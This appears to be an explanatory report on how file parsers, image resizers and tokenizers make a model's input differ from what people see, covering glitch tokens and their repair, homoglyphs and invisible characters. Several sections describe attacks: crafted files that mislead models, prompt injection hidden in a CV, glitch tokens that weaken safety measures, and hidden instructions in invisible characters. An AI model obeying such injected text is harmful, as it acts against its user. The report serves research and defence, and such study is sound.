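# How tokenizers, image resizers, text recognition and file parsers cause AI systems to misbehave

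## The software between a file and a model

A language model is a trained program that takes a sequence of numbers as input and produces text. It cannot open a Word document or a photograph, so products that use such models, such as chat assistants, include other software that converts users' files into a form the model accepts. Programs extracted text from PDF files for search, copying and accessibility long before anyone passed that text to a model. Users do not normally see the converted version, and if the conversion goes wrong, they get a fluent answer about something other than the document they supplied.

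A *non-learned component* is software in an AI system that developers do not train together with the model. Examples include tokenizers (programs that cut text into units), image resizers, document parsers and file converters. The name fits some of them only loosely, because they are also derived from data. Developers fit a tokenizer's list of units to a large sample of text, usually by a procedure called byte-pair encoding. Many engines for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters, are neural networks. Both still count as non-learned components because their makers build them separately and they stay fixed while the model is trained.

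The boundary between this software and the model is even less clear with *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text and can, for example, state the total on a photographed receipt. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), a benchmark study of handwritten forms, contrasts them with older OCR, which segments the page, extracts features and classifies characters in separate stages. A vision-language model maps the page image directly to text, so it needs no separate OCR engine, but a resizer usually still processes the image first.

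### From upload to model input

Suppose an insurance clerk types "Does the damage in the photo match the report?" into a chat assistant and attaches a phone photo and a surveyor's report.

Phones store the time, place and camera settings alongside the pixels of a photo. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to image input for the company's Claude models, Claude receives none of this metadata and only the first frame of an animation. The software also converts the file format, corrects the orientation and shrinks pictures that are too large. Claude processes an image in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, so an image takes up ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉ patches (the brackets mean rounding up). Each model has a maximum number of patches and a maximum edge length.

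Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. The page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, which exceeds the limit of 1,568 for Anthropic's standard-resolution models. The software shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels, about three quarters of the original pixel count, and then adds nine rows of empty pixels at the bottom to complete the last row of patches. Claude 4.7 and later models have a limit of 4,784 patches, so they receive the page at full size.

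Whether a picture shrinks before it reaches GPT-6 Astra depends on a setting in the request. At the "high" level of detail, OpenAI allows 2,500 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels shrinks to 1,600 by 1,600. The default setting leaves that picture at its original size. Shrinking removes fine detail such as small print. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, also crops pictures, which removes whole regions. According to *LMOD+* (2025), a benchmark of eye images, LLaVA resizes each image and crops it around the centre to a square of fixed size, typically 224 to 336 pixels a side. If the dent in the clerk's photo is near the edge of a wide picture, the crop may remove it.

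How the report is processed depends on its file type. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, which covers the company's programming interface, the software extracts only text from Word and PowerPoint files and leaves out embedded images and charts. Google gives a similar warning for its Gemini models, as does Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude* for the company's chat site. If the report were a Word file, all three systems would leave out a surveyor's sketch of the damage but keep the sentences that refer to it. For a spreadsheet, OpenAI's software parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary, so the input contains text that was not in the file.

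Software usually handles PDFs better. Anthropic's *PDF support* explains that the software turns each page into an image and supplies it alongside the page's extracted text. Google does much the same for Gemini, scaling large pages down to at most 3,072 by 3,072 pixels and small ones up to 768 by 768. The model then has two versions of every page, which may not match. If the page is a scan with no stored text, the model has only the image or the output of an OCR engine to work from.

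A file's length can also change what the model receives. On Anthropic's chat site, Claude analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages, so adding one page to a 100-page PDF can remove every chart from the input. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the product gives the model the first 110,000 tokens (units of text) of a single long text document and sends the rest to a search index. The model receives later passages only if a search retrieves them.

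A *chat template* is the rule that joins system, user and assistant messages into one marked-up string. Here it combines the clerk's question, which has needed no conversion so far, with the operator's standing instructions and the extracted text of the report. Companies publish little about this step. In *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reported tests in which the interface seemed to append attachments to the user's text without a file name. The thread does not settle whether this is right, but if it is, the model may have no clear sign of where the clerk's words end and the surveyor's begin.

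The tokenizer then cuts the string into *tokens*, units of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and passes each to the model as a number. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions the word "therapist", which a tokenizer may split into "the" and "rapist". The model would then receive two numbers instead of nine letters. Some tokenizers also replace variant forms of a character with a standard form before splitting the text.

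Inside the model, each token number selects an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training to represent the token. The embeddings for "cat" and "dog" tend to lie close together. Image patches also become embeddings. *Stellar* (2026), a paper on document search, describes the usual arrangement, in which a vision encoder extracts features from the patches and a trained adapter maps them into the space of the text embeddings. The model therefore receives the photo, the report and the question only as a table of embeddings. In *ELMM* (2025), a paper on models that combine text and images, *N* images of *M* regions each and *K* text tokens, with embeddings of *D* numbers, form a table of *NM* + *K* rows and *D* columns.

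### Human view and model view

The *human view* is what a person sees when opening a file, image or message in the usual application. The *model view* is what the model receives after all conversion steps. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet whose total is stored as 1,000,000 with a number format that displays thousands, an ordinary Excel feature. A person who opens the file sees $1,000, but common extractors, the programs that pull text out of document files, return 1,000,000.

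Neither program has crashed and the file is valid. This is a *parser differential*, also called parser confusion: two programs read the same valid input differently, here Excel and the extractor. Li traces such differences to three choices that whoever writes an extractor has to make, namely which parts of the file to read, whether to apply the display rules, and in what order to put content that the page arranges in two dimensions. Across files, photos and typed text, the choices can change the input in four ways:

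- Loss: content in the human view is missing from the model view, like the sketch in the Word report.
- Addition: the model view contains something extra, such as the speaker notes of a presentation, which the audience does not see during the slide show.
- Alteration: the content arrives with a different value or form, as $1,000 does when it turns into 1,000,000.
- Reordering: every word arrives, but in another sequence.

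*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) illustrates reordering with a page of two columns and three rows. A person reading across each row sees A, B, C, D, E, F. The file stores the left column first, so an extractor that follows the stored order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. If the left column holds names and the right column holds prices, no name is next to its price in the extracted text.

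Which of these changes occur depends on the *ingestion path*, the whole sequence of software that turns an upload into the model view in a given product. The same model can have several ingestion paths. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, for example, a developer who sends a PDF to Claude through the Converse interface gets only basic text extraction unless the request turns on citations. With citations on, Claude also receives page images. Anthropic says a three-page PDF uses about 1,000 tokens with text extraction alone and about 7,000 with page images included.

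In October 2026, Li tested eight products with files that showed people different content from what the model received. The files misled Anthropic's Claude chat assistant in 80% of trials and its coding agent, Claude Code, in 24%. They misled Google's Gemini assistant in 100% of trials and its coding agent, Antigravity, in 22%. The comparison between assistants and agents is rough because Li gave them different prompts and scored their answers by different methods. Liu and Ming make a closer comparison for PDFs, using nominally the same models behind different interfaces, and they too conclude that exposure depends mainly on the path a file takes to the model. Testing a model through one interface may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in another product.

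### Accidents, attacks and break-ins

Most differences between the two views arise without an attacker. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) studied one from everyday office work. People who write policy documents often mark important requirements in red or with a highlighter, and widely used converters keep the words but drop the colour. Of 6,462 Word documents in a public collection, 32.8% contained deliberate red text or highlighting.

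The researchers then asked a model to list the requirements that the author had marked in each of 76 documents. They scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the marked requirements and penalises listing others. The model scored 0.690 with the researchers' own parser, which preserved and labelled the formatting, 0.150 with Docling, a popular converter, and 0.075 with plain text. The model guessed instead of reporting that it could not tell, and with the Docling version it listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements as marked, about four times the rate with formatting preserved.

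An attacker can use the same mechanisms on purpose. They prepare a file that looks harmless in the human view but carries a different figure, claim or word order in the model view, then email it or post it as a template. In the attacks that Li studied, the attacker controls only the file, which follows the format's standard and opens normally. It may be impossible to tell an attack from an accident by the file alone, because scaled number formats and speaker notes are also common in legitimate documents.

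*Prompt injection*, which partly overlaps with these attacks, means placing instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them against its user's intent. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to rank that applicant first. A conversion step that adds invisible text can pass such an instruction to the model. But an injection can also be visible text on a web page, with no conversion fault involved. The inflated budget total, meanwhile, misleads a model without containing any instruction, so filters that look for suspicious commands would not detect it.

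File-handling software also has more familiar bugs that let an intruder run code on the computer that runs the system. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 312,868 security discussions from developers of AI projects. Unsafe deserialization, where loading a saved object can execute code hidden inside it, was among the most frequent problems in the sample they analysed by hand. They also describe how attackers compromised the Ultralytics software package so that it installed cryptocurrency miners. Such bugs can do serious damage, but they are outside the scope of this report because they do not work by changing what the model reads.

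### Why a capable model cannot repair the input

Stronger models will sometimes make these faults harmless, when the damage is partial and can be detected from the remaining text. They can't do so in general, because no model can distinguish two different inputs that became identical before reaching it. Its answers may vary by chance from one run to the next, but that variation doesn't depend on which input was the original. Image resizing is the clearest example, since two different pictures can shrink to exactly the same pixels.

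The same is true of the budget spreadsheet. A second spreadsheet that stores 1,000,000 and displays it in full would yield the same extracted total, although the right answer for its reader is a thousand times larger. Li isolated this effect by keeping the model and the question fixed and changing only the extracted text. The study covered four kinds of divergence and three models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, with ten trials each. Every model gave the misleading answer every time it received the faulty extraction, and the correct answer every time it received text from a clean version of the document. Claude Opus 5.5 even checked the inflated total against the individual items, but they added up to it because the extractor had left them unscaled too.

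Real losses are often less complete than this, because other parts of the input carry traces of what was lost. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the wording alone which requirements an author had coloured. Its AUC was 0.664, meaning that it ranked a coloured requirement above an uncoloured one about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing. A better classifier might extract more from the wording, so this score is not strictly a ceiling for methods without access to the formatting, as they call it. But no classifier could recover a choice of colour that left no trace in the wording.

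A model can get around the principle only by obtaining a second view of the file. Coding agents can do this because they have tools for opening files themselves. Antigravity unpacked the spreadsheets and inspected their parts. It gave the misleading total in one trial out of ten and sometimes reported that the cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. But access alone was not enough. Claude Code also unpacked the files, yet it gave the misleading stored figure in all ten trials.

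## Glitch tokens, the vocabulary entries a model hardly saw in training

Unlike the extractors in Li's tests, which dropped information about how a spreadsheet looks on screen, a tokenizer usually loses nothing, so software can turn its numbers back into the exact text the user typed. But a model has to learn what each number stands for from examples, and its training data contains almost no examples of some vocabulary entries. A *glitch token* is an entry that makes a model respond as if it had read something else, usually because the entry was rare or absent in training. Glitch tokens arise from how developers build vocabularies.

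### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding, the usual procedure for building a vocabulary, starts with single characters or with bytes, the units in which computers store text. It repeatedly joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text and adds the result to the vocabulary. Suppose the sample contains "he" twice, "the" six times, "tax" once and "zax", a username, four times. The pair "h" and "e" occurs eight times, more than any other, so "he" is the first new entry. The procedure then counts again with "he" as a single unit.

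| Merge | Units joined | Times they occur together | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h + e | 8 | he |
| 2 | t + he | 6 | the |
| 3 | a + x | 5 | ax |
| 4 | z + ax | 4 | zax |
| 5 | t + ax | 1 | tax |

The vocabulary now holds the six original letters and five new entries. To tokenize other text, the software applies the same merges in the same order, so "the" becomes one token and "hex" becomes "he" and "x". Developers stop adding entries when the vocabulary reaches their chosen size. The vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 entries, and that of Google's Gemma 4 has 262,144.

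The text sample used to build the tokenizer is usually smaller than the model's training text and may come from different places. Here "zax" became an entry only because one person's username was common in the sample. If the training text contains no posts by that person, the model is never trained on the entry.

The entry "ax" can go unused even if the two bodies of text match. The procedure created it as a step towards "zax" and "tax", and after the fifth merge no word in the sample contains "ax" as a separate token. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found many such leftovers in real vocabularies. GPT-2's vocabulary includes "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan".

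Each entry's embedding starts as arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts the embeddings of the tokens that occur in the text. The embedding of an absent token stays near its starting values, unless the developers use weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks a model's learned numbers towards zero. If a user later types the string, the model receives this embedding instead of the letters, and the embedding contains almost no information about the string.

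### The SolidGoldMagikarp discovery

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins published the first detailed description of the effect, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, which reported a set of strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 produce bizarre output. They were working on a method for finding prompts that lead a model to a chosen completion. The strange tokens had embeddings close to the average for the whole vocabulary, which fits the idea that training had hardly moved them.

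The best-known of these entries is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space at the front. Several of OpenAI's models could not repeat it. According to a contributor to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a social media thread from that February, ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" and an older model "disperse". The contributor used these wrong answers to work out which assistants came from which underlying model. Rumbelow and Watkins found that many other tokens made GPT-3 give varying answers under settings that should always produce the same one. They also found that the model reliably insulted Watkins.

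Several of the strings are the names of Reddit users. SolidGoldMagikarp had posted often on a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per post. OpenAI probably built its tokenizer from a sample that included many of these posts, but trained its models on text that included few or none. GPT-2's vocabulary also contains strings such as "InstoreAndOnline" and "externalToEVA", which appear to come from online shops and program files.

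ChatGPT appeared to be fixed by 14 February 2023, although other OpenAI models still behaved strangely. Later models have different vocabularies, so the original strings are mostly of historical interest.

Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer support the explanation. GPT-J and Phi-2 both reuse GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in both, but not in GPT-2 itself. GPT-NeoX's developers used the same dataset to build its tokenizer and train the model, which had only 10 confirmed under-trained entries. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reuses that tokenizer with other training text and had about 18 times as many. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's would produce this pattern.

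### Detecting under-trained entries

Trying thousands of strings by hand is slow, so Land and Bartolo developed a three-step automatic method. It works on *open-weight* models, whose learned numbers anyone can download.

The first step examines only the tokenizer. The software turns each entry into text and tokenizes that text again. If the result differs from the entry's original number, no user can produce the entry by typing, so the method sets it aside. It also sets aside entries that contain only part of a character, because they are hard to put into a test prompt.

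The second step ranks the remaining entries by how untrained they look. A model has a table of output embeddings, with which it scores every entry as the possible next token. Training pushes down the scores of wrong entries, so entries that are never right all drift in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take some entries that they know to be unused, average their output embeddings to get a reference *u*, and measure how far each entry's embedding *E* points away from it:

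distance = 1 − (*E* · *u*) / (‖*E*‖ ‖*u*‖)

A distance near zero suggests an under-trained entry. For the many models that have a separate table of input embeddings, the method uses a simpler signal, the length ‖*E*‖ of the input embedding, which tends to be small if the token rarely occurred in training.

The third step prompts the model with the most suspicious 2% of entries. Each prompt repeats the entry's string in a way that would make the model very likely to produce it again if it were a normal token. Land and Bartolo count an entry as confirmed only if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

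| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

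Land and Bartolo estimate that glitch tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1% of a model's vocabulary. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, but the smaller one has about four times as many confirmed glitch tokens, so the count depends on a model's training as well as its tokenizer.

Land and Bartolo could check the method on OLMo because its training text is public. The embedding measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that text. They also ran the third step on all 49,575 eligible entries and confirmed 191. Testing only the top 2% had already found 175 of these, so the ranking misses few of the entries that the prompts would confirm. Entries that cause milder trouble can still go unconfirmed, because the 1% threshold is strict.

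Land and Bartolo could test closed models only by asking them to repeat suspect strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of these strings and, after failing, sometimes could not distinguish the string from their own wrong answer. Some strings also caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) studied 182,517 tokens across seven models and introduced GlitchHunter, which searches for clusters in the embeddings. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the tokens that make a model most uncertain about what comes next. This method relies less on assumptions about what an untrained embedding looks like, which varies with the details of training.

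### How the entries get into a vocabulary

Usernames are only one source of glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo could trace some entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a family of models for program code, to single documents because the sample of text used to train its tokenizer is public. One file of solutions to a Wordle game, sorted by dialect, had produced several Swiss German entries. The Yi model's vocabulary contains "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", perhaps because faulty software turned the code for a new line into the letter n.

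*From Where Words Come* (2026) attributed 44% of the under-trained tokens in a smaller StarCoder2 model to variable names and parts of them. A large code repository can repeat one variable name thousands of times, and byte-pair encoding counts every repetition, even if they all come from one project. The study argues that developers can prevent many such tokens by limiting the influence of large repositories when they build the tokenizer.

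The last merges are especially risky because they join pairs that are rare in the sample, like the single "tax" in the example above. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers for Indian languages that shared the first 90% of their vocabularies. For the last 10%, one continued with ordinary byte-pair encoding, while the other added common sequences of several words. The second produced far fewer glitch tokens in small Llama models trained for the comparison.

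Adding entries to an existing vocabulary can cause the same problem. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) added Estonian tokens to a Llama 3 model and found that continuing the original merge procedure on Estonian text left noticeably fewer under-trained entries than a simpler method of extending the vocabulary. Developers can also delete unused entries afterwards. *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026), a study of trimming models to run on users' own devices, notes that leftover fragments are natural candidates for removal because they rarely occur as tokens.

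### Polluted Chinese entries and newer models

GPT-4o came with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, which OpenAI kept for later models including GPT-5. Land and Bartolo found entries in it that apparently came from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. Researchers at the 2025 EMNLP conference on language processing reported that over 23% of the long Chinese tokens in GPT's vocabulary concern pornography or gambling. This suggests that spam pages made up much of the Chinese text in the sample used to build the tokenizer, though it doesn't show how many of these tokens a model misreads.

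In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, which uses the same vocabulary and has open weights, so outsiders could inspect the embedding of every entry. About 936 embeddings are unusually short. Nearly all of them belong to reserved entries or to bytes that valid text never contains, so very few ordinary strings look completely untrained by this measure. Some of the longest embeddings belong to phrases from Chinese adult and gambling sites. Weight decay should shrink the embeddings of unused entries, and nobody has fully explained why these are so long.

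GPT-5 could identify one of the pornographic phrases as Chinese and connect it with watching something, so its training text must have contained the phrase at least occasionally. It failed to translate many others, while Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, translated every phrase in the same test. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The similar meanings suggest that the model had learned roughly what the token meant but not how to write it, which is a milder fault than having learned nothing about it.

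*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing glitch tokens, lists GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as current models that still have them. Only the evidence on GPT-5 clearly concerns a vocabulary entry. For Claude, the paper cites *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), in which Hruss found that a short message of ordinary words and punctuation could make Claude continue the user's text instead of answering it. Some readers reproduced this most of the time, while others failed in more than 30 attempts. The words are among the most common in English, so a lack of training examples can't explain the behaviour. Hruss attributed it to Claude treating the message as an incomplete prompt.

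*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"*, a post on the personal blog Austin's Nerdy Things, tested a related oddity more systematically, with 1,369 calls to the model. Bare Markdown symbols for headings and dividers often led Claude to write a whole document. Unlike glitch tokens, those symbols are extremely common in training text. The fault seems to lie in how the model identifies where a user's message ends.

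For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about an endless repetition loop. Under-trained tokens sent some older GPT models into repetition, but a loop alone is weak evidence of an under-trained token. In the blog's tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote "Done." 27 times and "Final." 23 times in one response to a message with no rare words.

### What GlitchPatch counts

Tang and colleagues tested a model on the string "fortawesome", which occurs in the names of software packages for the icon library Font Awesome. The model described an icon library when the text contained "fort awesome" as two words, but a game about building forts when it contained "fortawesome", which is a single token. A programmer who asks about the package could therefore get a fluent answer about something else.

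The researchers asked each model to repeat every entry in its vocabulary, spell it character by character and count its characters. An entry counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of these three tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 22,026 of 128,256 entries (17.17%) were glitch tokens. In Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-27B, 29,451 of 248,320 (11.86%) were.

These rates are far higher than the 0.1 to 1% that Land and Bartolo reported, but the two teams measured different things. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, because it receives the word as one number. Counting alone accounts for about a quarter of the failures in Llama-3.1-8B. The same model failed the repetition test on 11,733 entries, or 9.1% of the vocabulary.

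Even this lower rate is about 21 times the share that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. Land and Bartolo counted an entry only if the model gave it a probability below 1% on several prompts, whereas Tang and colleagues counted any entry that the model failed to copy exactly in one attempt. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, also used a single repetition prompt, and 4,743 of the 31,771 entries they tested in the chat version of Llama 2 7B failed it. Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 in Llama 2 7B. Differences between the model versions may contribute, but a gap this large is mostly due to the different tests.

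Tang and colleagues defend the counting test by arguing that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, so failures must depend on the token. Their results suggest that the model's general skill matters too. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the smaller 8B version but 6,148 fewer flagged entries. Failures to repeat an entry account for only 1,684 of that difference. The rest comes from entries that the models could repeat but not spell or count, where one would expect a more capable model to improve. The 17.17% is therefore better understood as the share of entries with which the model makes some error about characters than as the share that training missed.

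### Repairing the tokens

Deleting the merge that creates a glitch token replaces it with smaller, better-trained pieces, but can also stop the tokenizer from forming longer tokens that depend on it. In the example at the start of this section, deleting the merge of a and x would remove "ax", but it would also stop "zax" and "tax" from forming. Tang and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3.8-27B, where the glitch token "rastructure" is a step in forming "Infrastructure", which the model handles normally. Without the merge, "Infrastructure" breaks into three tokens and the model fails the tests on it.

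Deleting these merges repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because there are many more normal tokens, this amounted to about 8,100 repairs and 10,300 new failures, and the share of flagged tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.

GlitchPatch runs after the tokenizer has finished and doesn't change its merges. It looks up each token number in a table. If the number belongs to a known glitch token with an approved replacement, GlitchPatch substitutes a sequence of other tokens that spells exactly the same text. "Infrastructure" has its own number, which isn't in the table, so it stays a single token.

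Most strings have several possible replacements, and the best one differs from token to token. GlitchPatch scores the most promising candidates on 12 test prompts:

*U* = *N*fix / 12 − 2 × *N*reg / *m*₊ − 0.02 × Δ / 8

Here *N*fix is the number of failed prompts that the replacement fixes, *N*reg is the number of successful prompts that it breaks, *m*₊ is the number of prompts that succeeded before the replacement, and Δ is the number of tokens it adds. Suppose a glitch token originally passes 5 prompts and fails 7. A replacement fixes 6 of the failures, breaks 1 of the successes and adds 2 tokens. Its score is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.005 = 0.095, which is above the required 0.05. A replacement must also pass three basic checks and four prompts that were not used to choose it.

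On ten open models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.10% of the flagged entries. It never replaces a normal entry's number, so it broke no normal entry when the researchers tested each one separately. Some glitch tokens have no possible replacement. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens were single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens could spell.

The repair rate partly reflects what the researchers selected for, because the final tests change the wording but still ask for repetition, spelling and counting. The models' results on other tasks are a better guide to practical value. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and asked the models to answer questions about named things, copy sentences and complete program code. Average accuracy rose substantially, from 45.2% to 67.8%, but about a third of the answers were still wrong.

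Other methods change what happens inside the model. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) corrects abnormal values in the model's intermediate layers. GlitchEdit, from an earlier paper by members of the GlitchPatch team, blends a glitch token's embedding with the embeddings of neighbouring normal tokens. Fan and colleagues add a small trained component that switches on only when the input contains a glitch token.

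| Method | Average repair rate in its developers' first paper | Average repair rate in the GlitchPatch tests |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 50.06% | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | – | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | 86.88% | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 85.10% |

GlitchCleaner's developers reported a slightly higher rate than GlitchPatch's, but they used different models and a different definition of a glitch token. The right-hand column is a fairer comparison because all four methods were tested on the same entries, although one method's developers ran the tests. A company can add or remove GlitchPatch without altering the model, but the table of replacements must match the model exactly, so developers must rebuild the table after every update. Rebuilding it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 processors.

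### How much harm glitch tokens cause

Glitch tokens rarely affect the answers to ordinary questions. Tang and colleagues ran ten models on four standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, even under their broad definition. The repair was active on 489 questions, where it corrected only five answers and made two right answers wrong. A model can usually answer from the rest of the text if one unimportant string is unclear.

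The risk is greater when the answer depends on an exact string, such as a product name, a database field or an identifier in program code. An error in that string can spread if another program uses the model's output, for example to look up a customer record. The programming test had the highest share of affected questions, 7.6%. In three tasks built around glitch tokens, the unrepaired models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the sampled tokens. The researchers chose those inputs to contain glitch tokens, so 70.7% is not an estimate of how often users encounter the problem.

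An attacker could also insert glitch tokens into a request. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that these tokens can weaken models' safety measures, and reported the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the GlitchPatch tests, models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of harmful requests that contained glitch tokens, and to 6.1% of the same requests after the repair. Since the wording was identical, the difference came from how the software split the text into tokens.

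## Invisible characters, look-alike letters and uneven splitting of text

A model can also misread ordinary words if they arrive as an unusual sequence of tokens. Some texts contain invisible characters or characters that look like others, and some tokenizers split numbers, or all text in certain languages, into awkward pieces.

### Same appearance, different code

Unicode is the standard that gives each character a number so that computers can store it. The Latin "a" is number 97 and the Cyrillic "а", used in Russian, is number 1,072, although most fonts draw them identically. Characters that look alike but have different numbers are called *homoglyphs*. According to *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in text collections, they can disrupt machine translation and hate speech detection.

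If a tokenizer's vocabulary has an entry for "bank", the word becomes one token when all its letters are Latin. If the "a" is Cyrillic, the word doesn't match that entry, and the tokenizer may split it into three tokens: "b", the Cyrillic letter and "nk". The model then receives different tokens for two words that look the same to a person.

Unicode gives the two letters separate codes because they belong to different alphabets, which software must distinguish. It also includes invisible characters with legitimate uses, so their presence in a text is not evidence of an attack. Some control how neighbouring letters join in Indian scripts, and others set the reading direction when Arabic or Hebrew appears next to English.

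### The Bad Characters experiments

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) ran the founding experiments on how such characters affect language software in *Bad Characters*. They tested eight systems from Facebook, IBM, HuggingFace, Google and Microsoft, of which five were open models and three were commercial services. They changed the text in four ways: adding invisible characters, swapping letters for look-alikes, storing text in a different order from the one on screen, and adding characters that the display then deletes.

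Google Translate correctly left "paypal" as a company name when translating into Russian, but when Cyrillic letters replaced the Latin "a", it returned the Russian word for "father". In another example, a sentence displayed the account number 1234, but its French translation gave 4321, the order in which the file stored the digits. A toxicity detector's score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%.

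The researchers allowed up to five changes per text. For three of the tasks, they tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

| Task | Developer or publisher | Texts | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | IBM | 250 | Performance fell by up to 75% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Facebook | 100 | Chosen answer in 80.0% of attempts |
| Labelling names of people and places | HuggingFace | 500 | Chosen label in 90.2% of attempts |
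| Identifying the emotion in a text | HuggingFace | 500 | Chosen label in 79.2% of attempts |

A computer search picked the most damaging changes for each text, so these figures measure the effect of deliberate attacks, not of stray characters. The 90.2% figure is also generous, because it counts an attack as successful if even one token was labelled wrongly.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the eight systems, including IBM's detector. Boucher and colleagues thought the tokenizers probably discarded these characters. If so, a small decision about a non-learned component protected these models from one of the four kinds of change.

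The problem extends beyond language models. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with invisible characters returned none until the researchers reported the fault. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) also describes program code that appears to a human reviewer in a different form from the one processed by the compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program. After a 99-day disclosure process, developers patched dozens of compilers, code editors and code-hosting sites.

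### Newer models

In 2021, many language systems replaced any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker, which destroyed the information. Tokenizers for current language models usually split an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces instead, so the model still receives every character and may work out the word. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots recognise most look-alikes as the intended character but still fail on some.

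Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to stop candidates in online exams from pasting questions into a chatbot. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, they filled school maths problems with invisible characters. At the lowest of three densities, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. At the highest density, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems, but Qwen3-30B solved 2.2%.

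The invisible characters break words into single letters and add meaningless tokens. To separate these effects, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B problems without invisible characters, but still split into single characters. With its reasoning mode off, the model solved 91.4% of them, compared with 94.1% under normal splitting. It solved only 43.4% with invisible characters at the lowest density, so most of the harm came from the added tokens. Accuracy rose to 66.0% when the researchers told the model to remove the noise first, and to 78.8% when they showed it a worked example.

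Invisible characters can also carry hidden instructions. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, on trivia questions that contained a hidden instruction. Without tools or a hint about the hidden text, models followed the instruction in at most 1.1% of trials. With a tool for running code but no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%, depending on the model and the encoding. For the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding, it reached 98 to 100%, but only when the prompt also told the model about the hidden text. An attacker who controls only a document can't normally add such a hint, so the 0 to 11% range is the best guide to how often an agent would follow hidden instructions in an untrusted file, although newer models may behave differently.

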